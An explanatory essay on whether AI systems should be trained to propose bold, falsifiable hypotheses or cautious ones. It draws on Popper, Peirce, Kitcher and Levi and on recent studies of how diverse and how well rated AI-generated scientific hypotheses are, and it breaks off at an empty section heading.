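# Should AI systems be trained to propose bold, falsifiable hypotheses or cautious, safe ones?

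## What makes a hypothesis bold, and what makes it cautious?

A hypothesis is a proposed answer to an unsettled question. Scientists now ask AI systems for hypotheses, mostly using language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Developers can train these models to offer risky conjectures that an experiment could soon refute, or guarded answers close to what the field already believes. Which they should choose is partly a question for machine learning and partly one for the philosophy of science, where Karl Popper (1902–1994) argued that knowledge grows through bold guesses and hard attempts to refute them. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how much a hypothesis claims with how confidently someone asserts it.

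Suppose a pharmacologist asks an assistant what a newly made compound does to inflammation. The assistant might give any of these answers:

- The compound affects inflammation (90% likely).
- The compound lowers C-reactive protein, a protein in the blood that rises with inflammation (50% likely).
- The compound lowers C-reactive protein by at least 30% within two weeks, by blocking the receptor for interleukin-6, a signalling molecule that prompts the liver to make the protein (5% likely).

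The percentages are invented examples of prior probabilities, which are judgements of how likely each claim is before anyone tests it. The more specific answers also imply the less specific ones. If the receptor hypothesis is true, the compound lowers the protein, and if a fall in the protein counts as an effect on inflammation, the compound also affects inflammation.

### Content and probability

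The receptor hypothesis has a low probability because it combines several claims that must all be true. Say the compound has a 50% chance of lowering the protein at all. If it does, say there is a 25% chance that the fall reaches 30% within two weeks, and a 40% chance that a fall of that size happens through the interleukin-6 receptor. The probability of the whole hypothesis is then 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.05. Whatever the other two numbers were, the product could not be above 0.5, because no probability can exceed 1. Earman and Salmon, in the textbook chapter *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, write the general rule as Pr(H|K) ≥ Pr(H and X|K). Given background knowledge K, a hypothesis H with a further claim X added is never more probable than H alone, and is typically less probable.

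In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) described a good theory as a prohibition, and the more it forbids, the better it is. A forecast of rain on Friday and sun on Saturday has more content than a forecast of rain on Friday alone, but it is less likely to come true. Popper expressed this relationship as Ct(a) ≤ Ct(ab) and p(a) ≥ p(ab), where Ct is content, p is probability, a is the Friday forecast, b is the Saturday forecast, and ab is the two together. He concluded that high probability cannot be one of the aims of science, since anyone can achieve it by repeating tautologies.

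Popper (1959) made the idea of forbidding precise in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. A basic statement, in his terms, is any conceivable report of a single observation at a particular place and time, such as that one patient's C-reactive protein was 8 milligrams per litre on the morning of 3 March. A hypothesis is falsifiable if it contradicts some basic statements, which are its potential falsifiers. One hypothesis is more falsifiable than another if its potential falsifiers include all of the other's and more.

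If the protein stayed level in a trial, that would count against both the plain claim that the compound lowers it and the receptor hypothesis. But the receptor hypothesis would also fail if the protein dropped by only 20%, if a 40% drop took two months, or if the protein dropped by 40% in two weeks but a laboratory then showed that the compound never binds to the receptor. The bare claim that the compound affects inflammation is consistent with all of these results, and even with a rise in the protein, since a rise is also an effect. To refute it, someone would have to show that the compound changes nothing about inflammation in any tissue at any dose.

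Popper's example is the law that all heavenly bodies in closed orbits move in circles. Restricting the law to planets or loosening "circles" to "ellipses" weakens it, and whatever refutes a weakened version also refutes the original. But "all planets move in circles" and "all heavenly bodies in closed orbits move in ellipses" each have potential falsifiers that the other lacks, so neither is more falsifiable. Popper accepted this limit and held that any attempt to put all statements on one numerical scale must involve something arbitrary. Logic alone therefore cannot rank a conjecture in immunology against one in astronomy. Such a ranking needs another basis, such as the prior probability that experts in each field would give.

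Prior probability differs slightly from what Popper called logical probability, which depends on the form of a claim and ignores the evidence for it. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer has plenty of content because it conflicts with many conceivable observations. Yet an assistant that repeats it runs little risk of being refuted, because researchers made the relevant observations long ago. A cautious hypothesis is one that is likely to be true, either because it says little or because it repeats what the field already believes. A bold hypothesis rules out many observations and is improbable before it is tested, so a test could easily refute it.

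### Severe tests

A claim that is probably false is attractive because of what we can learn by testing it, though whether the test is worth running is a separate question. Popper's favourite case was Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that the sun bends starlight, so that stars close to the sun should appear to have moved slightly outwards. Daylight normally hides those stars, but Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed them during the solar eclipse of 1919, and astronomers could compare the plates with photographs of the same stars at night. A clear failure to find the predicted shift would have refuted the theory. Popper wrote that before Einstein, everybody would have expected a different result. He added in a footnote that classical physics could give about half the effect if light were treated as a stream of projectiles, which suggests that the real risk lay in the size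 of the shift.

Popper also recalled that few of the students around him at the time would have said they believed Einstein's theory, but they were impressed that it could so easily have failed. He contrasted it with the psychology of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler, using the example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save a child. A Freudian could put the first act down to repression and the second to sublimation, and an Adlerian could explain both by feelings of inferiority. Popper could think of no behaviour that either theory would exclude. He concluded that people who want to test a theory must agree beforehand which observations would refute it.

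Popper called a theory corroborated when it stood up to such tests. The degree of corroboration depends much more on how severe the tests were than on how many the theory passed. He remarked that Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron is better corroborated than the claim that all crows are black, even though people have seen a vast number of black crows. Similarly, ten studies that each find "some effect" on one of fifty measures of inflammation would do little to corroborate a hypothesis about the compound. A single trial could do much more if it found a 35% fall in two weeks and the fall disappeared when chemists altered the molecule so that it no longer fitted the receptor.

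Corroboration in this sense differs from probability. A successful trial might raise the probability of the receptor hypothesis from 5% to 60%. It might also raise the probability of the plain claim, that the compound lowers the protein, from 50% to 99%. The receptor hypothesis would have passed the harder test but still be less probable. Popper proved that if one claim entails another, no evidence can make the first more probable than the second, and he concluded that "if you value high probability, you must say very little".

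Popper went further and denied that evidence ever makes a theory probable. He saw corroboration as a report on a theory's past performance, and called preferring the better-corroborated theory "risky but rational". John Maynard Keynes thought that supporting instances do raise the probability of a generalisation, whether someone proposed it before or after seeing them. Popper replied that this view would give scientists no reason to go beyond their observations. Few people who build AI systems could accept Popper's denial, since they want a model to estimate how likely its conjectures are. They can reject it and keep the rest of his account, because the rule that added content lowers probability is a theorem of the probability calculus, and Keynes accepted it too.

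### When a test fails, what has failed?

Suppose the protein does not fall in the trial. The prediction that it would fall depended on the receptor hypothesis and on several other assumptions: that the patients took their capsules and absorbed the compound, that the laboratory measured the protein correctly, and that no infection was pushing the level up. Logically, the result shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* presents it as an immediate objection to any simple account of falsification. If a defender can always blame an auxiliary assumption, no hypothesis seems falsifiable.

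Popper wrote in 1934 that a failed prediction falsifies the whole system from which it follows, and that often only the investigator's "scientific instinct" suggests which part to change. He noted that a defender can save a theory by adding a special assumption, redefining a term, distrusting the experimenter or doubting the theorist's reasoning. He called this objection to falsifiability logically incontestable. No one can tell from a theory's form alone whether its supporters will accept a refutation.

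Popper replied with a rule that scientists should accept a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable. The standard good example is Neptune. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They could work out from this where to point their telescopes, and in 1846 they found the planet. Popper's bad example was the Marxists of his own day, who blamed counter-revolutionaries for the survival of capitalism but drew no new prediction from that explanation. For the compound, "the patients absorbed too little of it" is an acceptable excuse because it implies low levels in the blood, which a laboratory can measure. "It works only in receptive patients" is a bad excuse if the only way to identify receptive patients is to see who improved.

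The rule is hard to apply, as Popper himself found. In 1934 he cited the contraction hypothesis of FitzGerald and Lorentz as an unsatisfactory way to rescue a theory. They proposed that objects shrink along their direction of motion, which explained why Michelson and Morley had failed to detect the earth's movement through the ether. Popper wrote that the hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences. He later admitted in a footnote that this was a mistake, which the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum had pointed out, and claimed only that the hypothesis was less testable than special relativity.

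In logic, one genuine counterexample refutes a universal law, but Popper allowed that in practice a single one is never enough, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He wanted a reproducible effect, and he compared the scientists who decide which reports to accept with a jury whose verdict a later court may overturn. Falsifiability therefore depends partly on what people do with a hypothesis. An AI assistant can help make its conjecture falsifiable by naming the result that would refute it and listing the assumptions that a tester should check first.

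### Content and confidence

The table's four answers to the pharmacologist show that how much a claim rules out can vary separately from how firmly someone asserts it.

| | Tentative assertion | Confident assertion |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules out much** | *A bold conjecture offered as a conjecture.* "Here is a long shot, at about 5%: the compound lowers C-reactive protein by at least 30% in two weeks by blocking the interleukin-6 receptor. A smaller fall would refute it." | *A bold claim stated as fact.* "The compound lowers C-reactive protein by at least 30% in two weeks by blocking the interleukin-6 receptor." |
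| **Rules out little** | *A hedge too vague to refute.* "The compound may play some role in inflammation, in some patients and under some conditions." | *A truism stated firmly.* "Inflammation involves many signals, and a compound that acts on them can change its course." |

Popper's ideal scientist belongs in the top left cell. Popper praised "bold conjectures" but added that nobody should uphold them dogmatically, and he distrusted "the craving to be right". The answer in the top right cell makes the same claim, and the same trial result would refute it, but the assistant doesn't mention the 95% chance that the claim is wrong. If it is wrong, the answer is a hallucination, a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. The tentative answer in the top left cell is not a hallucination even if the trial refutes it, because the assistant never presented it as established.

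A hedge is wording that expresses less confidence in a claim or makes the claim vaguer. "About 5% likely" only lowers the confidence. "In some patients and under some conditions" changes the content, so the answer claims only that something exists somewhere. The Internet Encyclopedia's example of such a claim is "unicorns exist", since however many places a searcher has looked, there might still be one somewhere else. "May" can have either effect, and a reader often cannot tell which. A developer trying to reduce overconfidence wants the model to state lower probabilities, but could easily get vaguer claims instead.

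Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often claims are true. About 70% of the claims to which a calibrated model assigns 70% confidence are true. Calibration concerns only the columns of the table, not the rows. A model that offers a hundred conjectures at 5% confidence each, and is right about five of them, is well calibrated, and some ways of scoring stated probabilities reward this. But its precision, the share of its proposed claims that turn out to be true, is only 5%, so a developer who looked at precision alone would rate the model very poorly.

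Abstention (declining to answer or saying "I don't know") is not in the table because it makes no claim about the compound. It can be the right response when a model has nothing useful to offer, but as a general policy for research it has the drawback of producing no hypotheses. Popper made fun of this policy in a reply to the philosopher Eino Kaila, writing that if the aim were to avoid conflict with reality, the safest course would be to have no hypotheses at all.

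### Novelty and null hypotheses

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper used the word "bold" in two ways. A theory can be bold because it disagrees with accepted views, as Copernicus's claim that the earth moves did, or because it makes predictions that observation might refute. Creation myths are often bold in the first way but never in the second. Popper thought that even Copernicus's system at first made no predictions that could have falsified it, though later astronomers found ways to test it. He distinguished empirical science by the risk of refutation together with a readiness to look for it.

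The more a claim differs from what people have already proposed, the more novel it is, but a novel claim need not be true, testable or even interesting. The claim that the compound has some unspecified effect on the mood of left-handed people may be new, but it rules out almost nothing. A conjecture that someone published forty years ago and nobody tested may be bold and falsifiable without being new. Many falsifiable claims are also cautious. "Paracetamol lowers fever" would be false if fevers stopped responding to the drug, but no doctor expects that.

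A null hypothesis, the claim that there is no effect, relation or difference, can be bold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates the law of the conservation of energy as "There is no perpetual motion machine", which rules out such a machine anywhere, at any time. Or suppose that every close chemical relative of the new compound lowers C-reactive protein. The claim that this one leaves the protein unchanged at every dose is then improbable beforehand, and one reproducible fall would refute it. The claim needs a margin, such as "changes the level by less than 5%", and a trial large enough to detect a bigger change. A tiny trial will probably find nothing whether or not the compound works, so surviving one counts for very little by Popper's standard.

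To change where a model's hypotheses fall in the table, developers have to turn distinctions like these into a training signal. Many use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict which outputs people or a community prefer, or from an LLM judge, which is a language model asked to rate an output's quality or novelty. Either can score the receptor hypothesis within seconds, whereas the trial that could refute it takes at least two weeks.

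## When is an unlikely hypothesis worth testing?

A laboratory that tests the receptor hypothesis has a 95% chance of finding it false. The trial can still be a good use of money if success would be valuable enough. In the simplest case the test gives a conclusive answer and a negative result is worth nothing. Testing then pays if

p × V > c,

where p is the probability that the hypothesis is true, V is the value of finding out that it is true, and c is the cost of the test. Say a test costs 2, in any unit. A hypothesis that has a 5% chance of being true, and would be worth 100, brings an expected gain of 0.05 × 100 − 2, or +3. A hypothesis that is 95% likely but worth only 1 brings 0.95 × 1 − 2, or about −1. The laboratory would lose by testing the cautious hypothesis, even though the result would nearly always be positive.

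The break-even probability is c/V, which is 2% for a hypothesis worth 100. Under this rule, a hypothesis gets no credit just for being bold. The receptor hypothesis is a tenth as likely as the plain claim that the compound lowers C-reactive protein, so at equal cost it has to be worth more than ten times as much to be the better test. It might be worth that much, because if it were confirmed, chemists would know which part of the molecule to improve and which diseases to try.

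V is the value of finding out, which can be small even when the truth matters a lot. If doctors already prescribe a drug because they are 95% sure it works, confirming this changes little. But learning that it does not work might be worth 100, which would give the test the same expected gain as the long shot, +3. Whoever proposes that trial is in effect proposing the bold hypothesis that the accepted view is wrong.

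### Expected information

By information theory's measure, testing an improbable claim yields little information on average. The information in a result, in bits, is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability of that result beforehand. Confirming a 5% claim yields 4.32 bits, but that happens only one time in twenty. The other nineteen times, the claim turns out false, as expected, and the result yields 0.074 bits. The average is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or about 0.29 bits.

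A yes-or-no test of a 95% claim also yields about 0.29 bits, the same as for a 5% claim, because the probabilities of the two results are swapped. A test of a 50% claim yields 1 bit, the most that any yes-or-no test can give. Someone who wanted only information would therefore choose claims near even odds and avoid both truisms and long shots. But bits measure how much uncertainty a result removes, not how useful the answer is. Long shots are worth testing only if the rare success is worth much more than the time and resources spent on all the failures.

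### Do surprising ideas pay off?

Citations give some evidence of how useful unlikely hypotheses have been in human science. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, analysed nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. Their statistical model used earlier papers to predict which keywords would appear together in the next year's papers and which journals those papers would cite together. They counted a paper as surprising if the model had given its combination of keywords or journals a low probability.

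They then looked for hits, meaning the 10% most cited papers of each year. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely as random papers to be hits, and papers with the most surprising mix of cited journals were four times as likely. Papers that were surprising in both ways were about five times as likely, and nearly half of them were hits.

These differences are large, but they concern only published papers. A project that joined two distant fields and found nothing may never have become a paper. Suppose that 80% of conventional projects reach publication and 10% of those papers become hits, while only 16% of surprising projects reach publication and 50% of those papers become hits. Both kinds of project would then have the same 8% chance of producing a hit. We can't calculate the true publication rates from a database of papers, because it leaves out the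 projects that were never published.

Citation impact doesn't measure truth either. One of the papers that Shi and Evans discuss introduced a computer program for searching protein and DNA databases. It is among the 15 most cited papers of all time, and its mix of cited journals was more surprising than that of 97% of papers, but a search tool is neither true nor false. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, which uses citations to forecast impact, acknowledges that citation counts depend on the field and on social dynamics. An unusual combination of topics is a kind of novelty, which is a poor guide to how much a hypothesis rules out.

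The evidence does not favour the strangest possible ideas either. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, an analysis of 17.9 million papers, found that the highest-impact work mostly drew on very conventional combinations of earlier research, with a few unusual ones added. Similarly, Shi and Evans found that Nobel prize-winning papers had surprising keywords but cited a less surprising mix of journals than the average paper.

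### Cheap guesses first

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) paid more attention to the resources a test requires. He treated choosing hypotheses as a problem in what he called the economy of research. *Reflections on Peirce's Concepts of Testability and The Economy of Research* (2022) quotes him as measuring testability in "money, time, energy, thought". In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he said that if one hypothesis could be tested in two or three days and another would take a month, the quicker one should be tested first, "even if its apparent likelihood is a good deal less".

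A hypothesis that is quick to test can be worth testing first even if it is much less likely than the alternative. Suppose that at most one of two explanations is true, and that the investigator stops on finding it. One takes 30 days to test and has a 60% chance of being true. The other takes 3 days to test and has a 10% chance. Starting with the quick test takes 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 days on average, and starting with the slow one takes 30 + 0.4 × 3 = 31.2 days. Because the quick test takes a tenth of the time, it should go first as long as its hypothesis is more than a tenth as likely as the other, which here means more than 6%.

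Testing a bold hypothesis is often easier to justify because a specific claim can be quick to refute. If the claim is that a compound binds to the interleukin-6 receptor, a laboratory might learn in a few days, without involving patients, that it does not bind at all.

Peirce called it "a very grave mistake" to attach much importance to prior probabilities, except in extreme cases, because they are mostly subjective. But he didn't think all guesses were equally good. In a passage that *Peircean abduction* quotes, he imagined investigators who explained a surprising result in the laboratory by the position of the planets, or by what the dowager empress had been doing five hours earlier. If such guesses were as likely to be true as sensible ones, he wrote, science could never have made any progress. So even on Peirce's view, investigators have to estimate probabilities well enough to rule out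 guesses like these without testing them.

### Dividing the work

A community can test several hypotheses at once, so it has reason to back some that a lone investigator would leave aside. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that any one chemist has a better chance with crystallography, so all of them choose it. But only model-building could have revealed the structure, so the problem remains unsolved.

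Kitcher supposed that a method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it, quickly at first and then more slowly. In one version, n workers have a chance of pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)). Here pᵢ is the chance that method i would have with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. If there are N workers and only one of the two methods can succeed, the best number to put on the more promising method is

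n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, with k = 0.2, p₁ = 60% for crystallography and p₂ = 30% for model-building. The formula gives 11.7, so about 12 should use crystallography and 8 should build models. Their combined chance of success is about 78%, compared with 59% if all 20 use crystallography. The eight model-builders add 24 percentage points, while eight more crystallographers would add only about 4.

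Dividing the work helps only if ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. If model-building had a ceiling of 1%, the difference would be 4.09, which is more than the kN of 4, so all 20 workers should stay with crystallography. An unlikely hypothesis is worth testing when there are plenty of workers, when a few workers are enough to make progress, or when its chance of success is not too far below that of the leading hypothesis.

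Kitcher's historical example was continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept working on the idea. Kitcher thought geology was better off for it, even if du Toit's own choice was irrational. He distinguished believing a theory from pursuing it, and held that someone who cares about the whole community's success can reasonably pursue a theory they think is probably false. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, later developed the idea and found that mavericks lead their more conventional colleagues to produce more, so a mix of the two is ideal in many fields.

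If the chemists are competing for a prize, some will move to the less promising method because they would have fewer rivals there. With the numbers above, Kitcher's formula for this case gives about 13 chemists working on crystallography and 7 on models, which is close to the best division. A shared AI assistant could instead lead scientists to choose the same approach. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that scientists exploring research directions often ask it what to investigate. If one model gave every laboratory the same likeliest answer, those laboratories would be in the position of Kitcher's unlucky chemists.

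### False positives

Kitcher assumed that everyone could recognise a correct answer once they had it. Most experiments are less reliable. A common design has a power of 80%, which means that it detects a real effect 80% of the time, and a false-positive rate of 5%, which means that it reports an effect in 5% of cases where there is none. The share of positive results that are true is then

0.8p / (0.8p + 0.05(1 − p)).

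For 10,000 hypotheses with the same prior probability, this works out as follows:

| Prior probability | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |

When hypotheses have only a 1% chance of being true, six out of seven positive results are false. If a model proposes mostly such hypotheses, most of the discoveries a laboratory records will be false unless it demands more evidence. The laboratory can repeat the test. If the errors in the two tests are independent, a second positive result raises the probability that the hypothesis is true from 14% to 72%. The laboratory can also test a more exact prediction, which is less likely to come true by chance. If this lowers the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% and the power stays the same, 62% of the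 positive results for these hypotheses would be true.

Errors also change the expected-value rule. If acting on a false positive costs L, perhaps because a company starts to develop a useless drug, the expected gain from a test becomes 0.8pV − 0.05(1 − p)L − c. For the 5% hypothesis worth 100, this is 2 − 0.0475L, which is negative if L is above about 42. The obvious response is to follow a positive result with another test before investing.

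The American philosopher Isaac Levi (1930–2018) thought that the evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends on how much the hypothesis says as well as on how probable it is. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, traces his whole programme to his first book, *Gambling with Truth*. Levi gave acceptance two basic aims, truth and information (*The value of truth and the value of information*, 2006). A specific answer is riskier than a vague one but worth more if it is right.

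In a simplified version of this trade, a claim scores a × P + (1 − a) × C, where P is its probability, C is its content on a scale from 0 to 1, and a is the weight on avoiding error. Levi held that no false answer should be worth more than a true one, so a has to be at least 0.5. Say the pharmacologist's three answers have contents of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9:

| Answer | Probability | Score at a = 0.8 | Score at a = 0.5 |
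|---|---|---|---|
| Affects inflammation | 90% | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Lowers the protein | 50% | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Receptor hypothesis | 5% | 0.22 | 0.48 |

A cautious investigator would accept only the vague claim and a bolder one would accept the middle claim, but neither would accept the receptor hypothesis. If later experiments raised the probability of the receptor hypothesis to 95% and that of the middle claim to 99%, the receptor hypothesis would score highest at both weights. So Levi's account rewards content without allowing anyone to assert a 5% guess as fact, even if that guess is the best hypothesis to test.

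Refusing to accept anything is also risky. *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015) quotes William James's 1896 remark that leaving a question open carries "the same risk of losing the truth" as answering yes or no.

### More hypotheses than tests

Many laboratories already have more ideas than they can test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, and about 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% of the respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Hall also notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have over-represented frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for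 Science*, that the team had not examined the quality of the untested hypotheses, though many seemed worth considering.

When tests are scarce, a hypothesis has to be worth more than the cost of testing it and also be a better use of a test than the alternatives. A simple way to compare hypotheses is by expected value per unit of cost, pV/c. The 5% hypothesis worth 100 scores 2.5 at a cost of 2. A 60% hypothesis worth 10 scores 3 at the same cost, so if only one can be tested, it should be that one. If the 5% hypothesis were worth 200, it would score 5 and should be tested instead. Scarcity therefore raises the standard for bold and cautious hypotheses alike, and a likely claim that is worth little has no advantage in meeting it.

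A long queue also makes a good estimate of p, V or c more useful relative to another unranked idea. An assistant that proposes a hundred long shots without saying how likely they are, or how to refute them cheaply, mainly adds to the laboratory's reading. Codreanu suggested to Gamble that AI could help by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value, but weighing an easy, incremental test against an expensive, uncertain one would still take judgement. For now, scientists seem to be drawn towards safer work. Nearly half of those in the survey said that AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, and Shi and Evans found that researchers already tended to stay close to familiar combinations of topics. Scarce tests also limit any training reward that depends on test results.

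### What a check costs

Mathematics is the main exception to this scarcity. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) explains that an AI agent can write a proof in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can verify every step. A failed attempt uses only some computing time, so a system can make a great many attempts. There are also almost no false positives. If Lean accepts a proof of a conjecture that experts had thought 1% likely, the conjecture is true, provided that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

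Some systems also check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Google DeepMind's Aletheia has one component that writes such proofs and another that looks for flaws and sends them back for revision. In February 2026 it solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in the First Proof challenge within the week allowed. But a checker needs a finished proof to work on, so if an agent searches for a proof and finds none, the conjecture may still be true. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, also warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces results faster than people can review them.

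Testing is much slower in biology and medicine. Finding the structure of a single protein by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000, according to *A new golden age of discovery* (2024). A clinical trial can cost far more, and a failed one may expose patients to side effects without benefit or delay a treatment that would have helped them. If a hypothesis would be worth 100 if true, a test that costs 0.01 is worth running when the hypothesis has more than a 0.01% chance of being true. If the test costs 20, that chance must be above 20%, so the 5% hypothesis isn't worth testing.

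A cheap preliminary test can make an unlikely hypothesis worth testing. Suppose a hypothesis has a 5% chance of being true, confirming it would be worth 100, and the full test costs 20. Going straight to the full test gives an expected gain of 0.05 × 100 − 20, or −15. Now suppose a laboratory screen costs 1, passes 90% of true hypotheses and stops 90% of false ones. The hypothesis has a 14% chance of passing, and if it passes, its probability of being true rises to about 32%. Running the full test only after a pass gives an expected gain of 0.045 × 100 − 1 − 0.14 × 20, or +0.7.

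Gary Peltz of Stanford University used a screen of this kind to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz chose two candidates, and Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's hypothesis-generating agent, chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted cell regeneration. Five drugs are too few to compare Co-Scientist's choices with a scientist's, and a drug that works on cells may still fail in patients. But the screen ruled out three of the five candidates before anyone had to pay for a clinical trial.

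## How adventurous are the hypotheses that AI systems propose?

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 language models propose hypotheses for the research questions behind 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They then invited the scientists who wrote the preprints to rate the hypotheses. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

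The models had to answer each paper's question without seeing its hypotheses. The team used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract those hypotheses and, separately, to write a summary of the background that ended in a question. In one example, the background explains that some lenders make groups of poor borrowers jointly responsible for each other's loans, and the question is why borrowers repay these loans more often than individual ones. The paper's hypothesis was that group members watch and put pressure on one another.

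Some questions give away the answer, since "Does A increase B?" is nearly a hypothesis. To catch these, the team had GPT-4.1 reword 1,000 hypotheses 20 times each, then used a program to score how close in meaning each rewording was to the original. Because 95% of the rewordings scored above 0.82, the team discarded any background or question containing a sentence that scored above 0.82 when compared with the authors' hypothesis.

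The team gave each author five hypotheses, chosen to be as different from each other as possible. The author scored each from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt it. Of the 26 models, 19 answered directly, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Five were reasoning models, such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem in text before answering. The other two were agents that search the web. Most of the 26 date from 2024 and 2025, so the survey is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

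### Similar ideas and few nulls

The non-reasoning models tended to give similar hypotheses for the same paper, even when different companies had built them. A laboratory that asked ten of these models for ideas would get much less variety than it might expect. The reasoning models' hypotheses varied more, and differed from the scientists' hypotheses as well as from one another. Bao and colleagues could not establish whether reasoning models' hypotheses vary more or less than people's do.

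Every model, including the agents that could search the web, proposed null hypotheses less often than the scientists did. The instructions may explain part of this, because they specified "publishable" hypotheses and journals publish few null results. But the scientists' hypotheses came from papers they wrote for publication, so the scientists were under similar pressure. Some null hypotheses are bold, and a model that rarely proposes nulls will miss them.

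### Which ideas scientists would adopt

The scientists' willingness to adopt a hypothesis depended much more on how probable they thought it was than on how novel. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point higher for probability than another, their willingness to adopt it was 0.31 points higher on average, with the other ratings held equal. The corresponding difference was 0.13 points for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The difference for probability was slightly larger in biology and medicine, at about 0.33 points, than in social science, at 0.27.

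Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. They rated these ideas as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and were more willing to adopt them even after statistical adjustment for those ratings. Medical researchers were the most willing to adopt the AI models' ideas and social scientists the least, a difference that came mainly from senior social scientists.

Bao and colleagues conclude that scientists are risk-averse. The ratings are consistent with that, but a scientist who followed the expected-value rule would also prefer the more probable of two equally valuable hypotheses. The survey did not measure how much each hypothesis would be worth if true or how much it would cost to test, so we can't tell whether 0.31 is too much weight to give to probability. Nobody tested the hypotheses either, so we don't know whether the ones rated improbable were brilliant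 or silly.

Social scientists gave the models' ideas lower ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability than scientists in other fields did. By contrast, *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026), which concerns research on gender and race inequality, reports that raters thought the AI systems' theories were better than the human ones. But the human scientists had more diverse ideas, and their pooled judgement was more accurate for some predictions. Both studies therefore find some narrowness in AI ideas in social science.

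### Can a model judge the ideas instead?

Surveys like this are slow, so developers often use an LLM judge instead. Bao and colleagues gave three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and an o4-mini agent with web search) the same rating instructions as the scientists. No judge's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure of quality, which means they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' scores. The judges rated nearly everything slightly above the middle of the scale, and telling them to use extreme scores barely helped.

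The team also tried pairs of hypotheses that one scientist had rated differently. Three leading reward models picked the scientist's favourite 47% to 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. LLM judges did better when asked directly which hypothesis was better, at 53% to 61%, but their answers changed when the team swapped the order of the hypotheses or reworded the question.

A reward model that the team trained on the scientists' ratings did better. In biology, it matched their ratings on novelty for 69% of pairs, on feasibility for 62% and on probability for 67%. As a rough comparison, two reviewers of the same pair of conference papers agree on which is better about 61% of the time. So a model can learn much of what experts consider novel or plausible, but the ratings contain no information about whether the hypotheses are true beyond what the experts already believed.

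### From the survey to science as a whole

Bao and colleagues separately analyzed 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with no null claim had been falling, but it rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and rose more in medicine. Medical papers also covered a wider range of topics at first and then a narrower one. These results fit the survey, but they come from comparing two periods, so anything else that changed in scientific publishing after 2022 could have contributed.

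The team also built a simulation of a field in which scientists use AI for a growing share of their work. The simulated AI lets them run more studies, but it also makes the studies' errors more alike and leads scientists to leave out null results. If the errors of n studies of one question have a correlation of ρ with each other, the studies are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, ten studies are worth about 3.6, and even a million are worth no more than five. In the simulation, a field that relied entirely on AI scored 0.47 for knowledge, where 1 means no error. When the team switched off the suppression of null results, it scored 0.76. These numbers show how much harm would follow if AI affected science in the way the team assumed. They are not evidence that it does.

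### Bridges between papers

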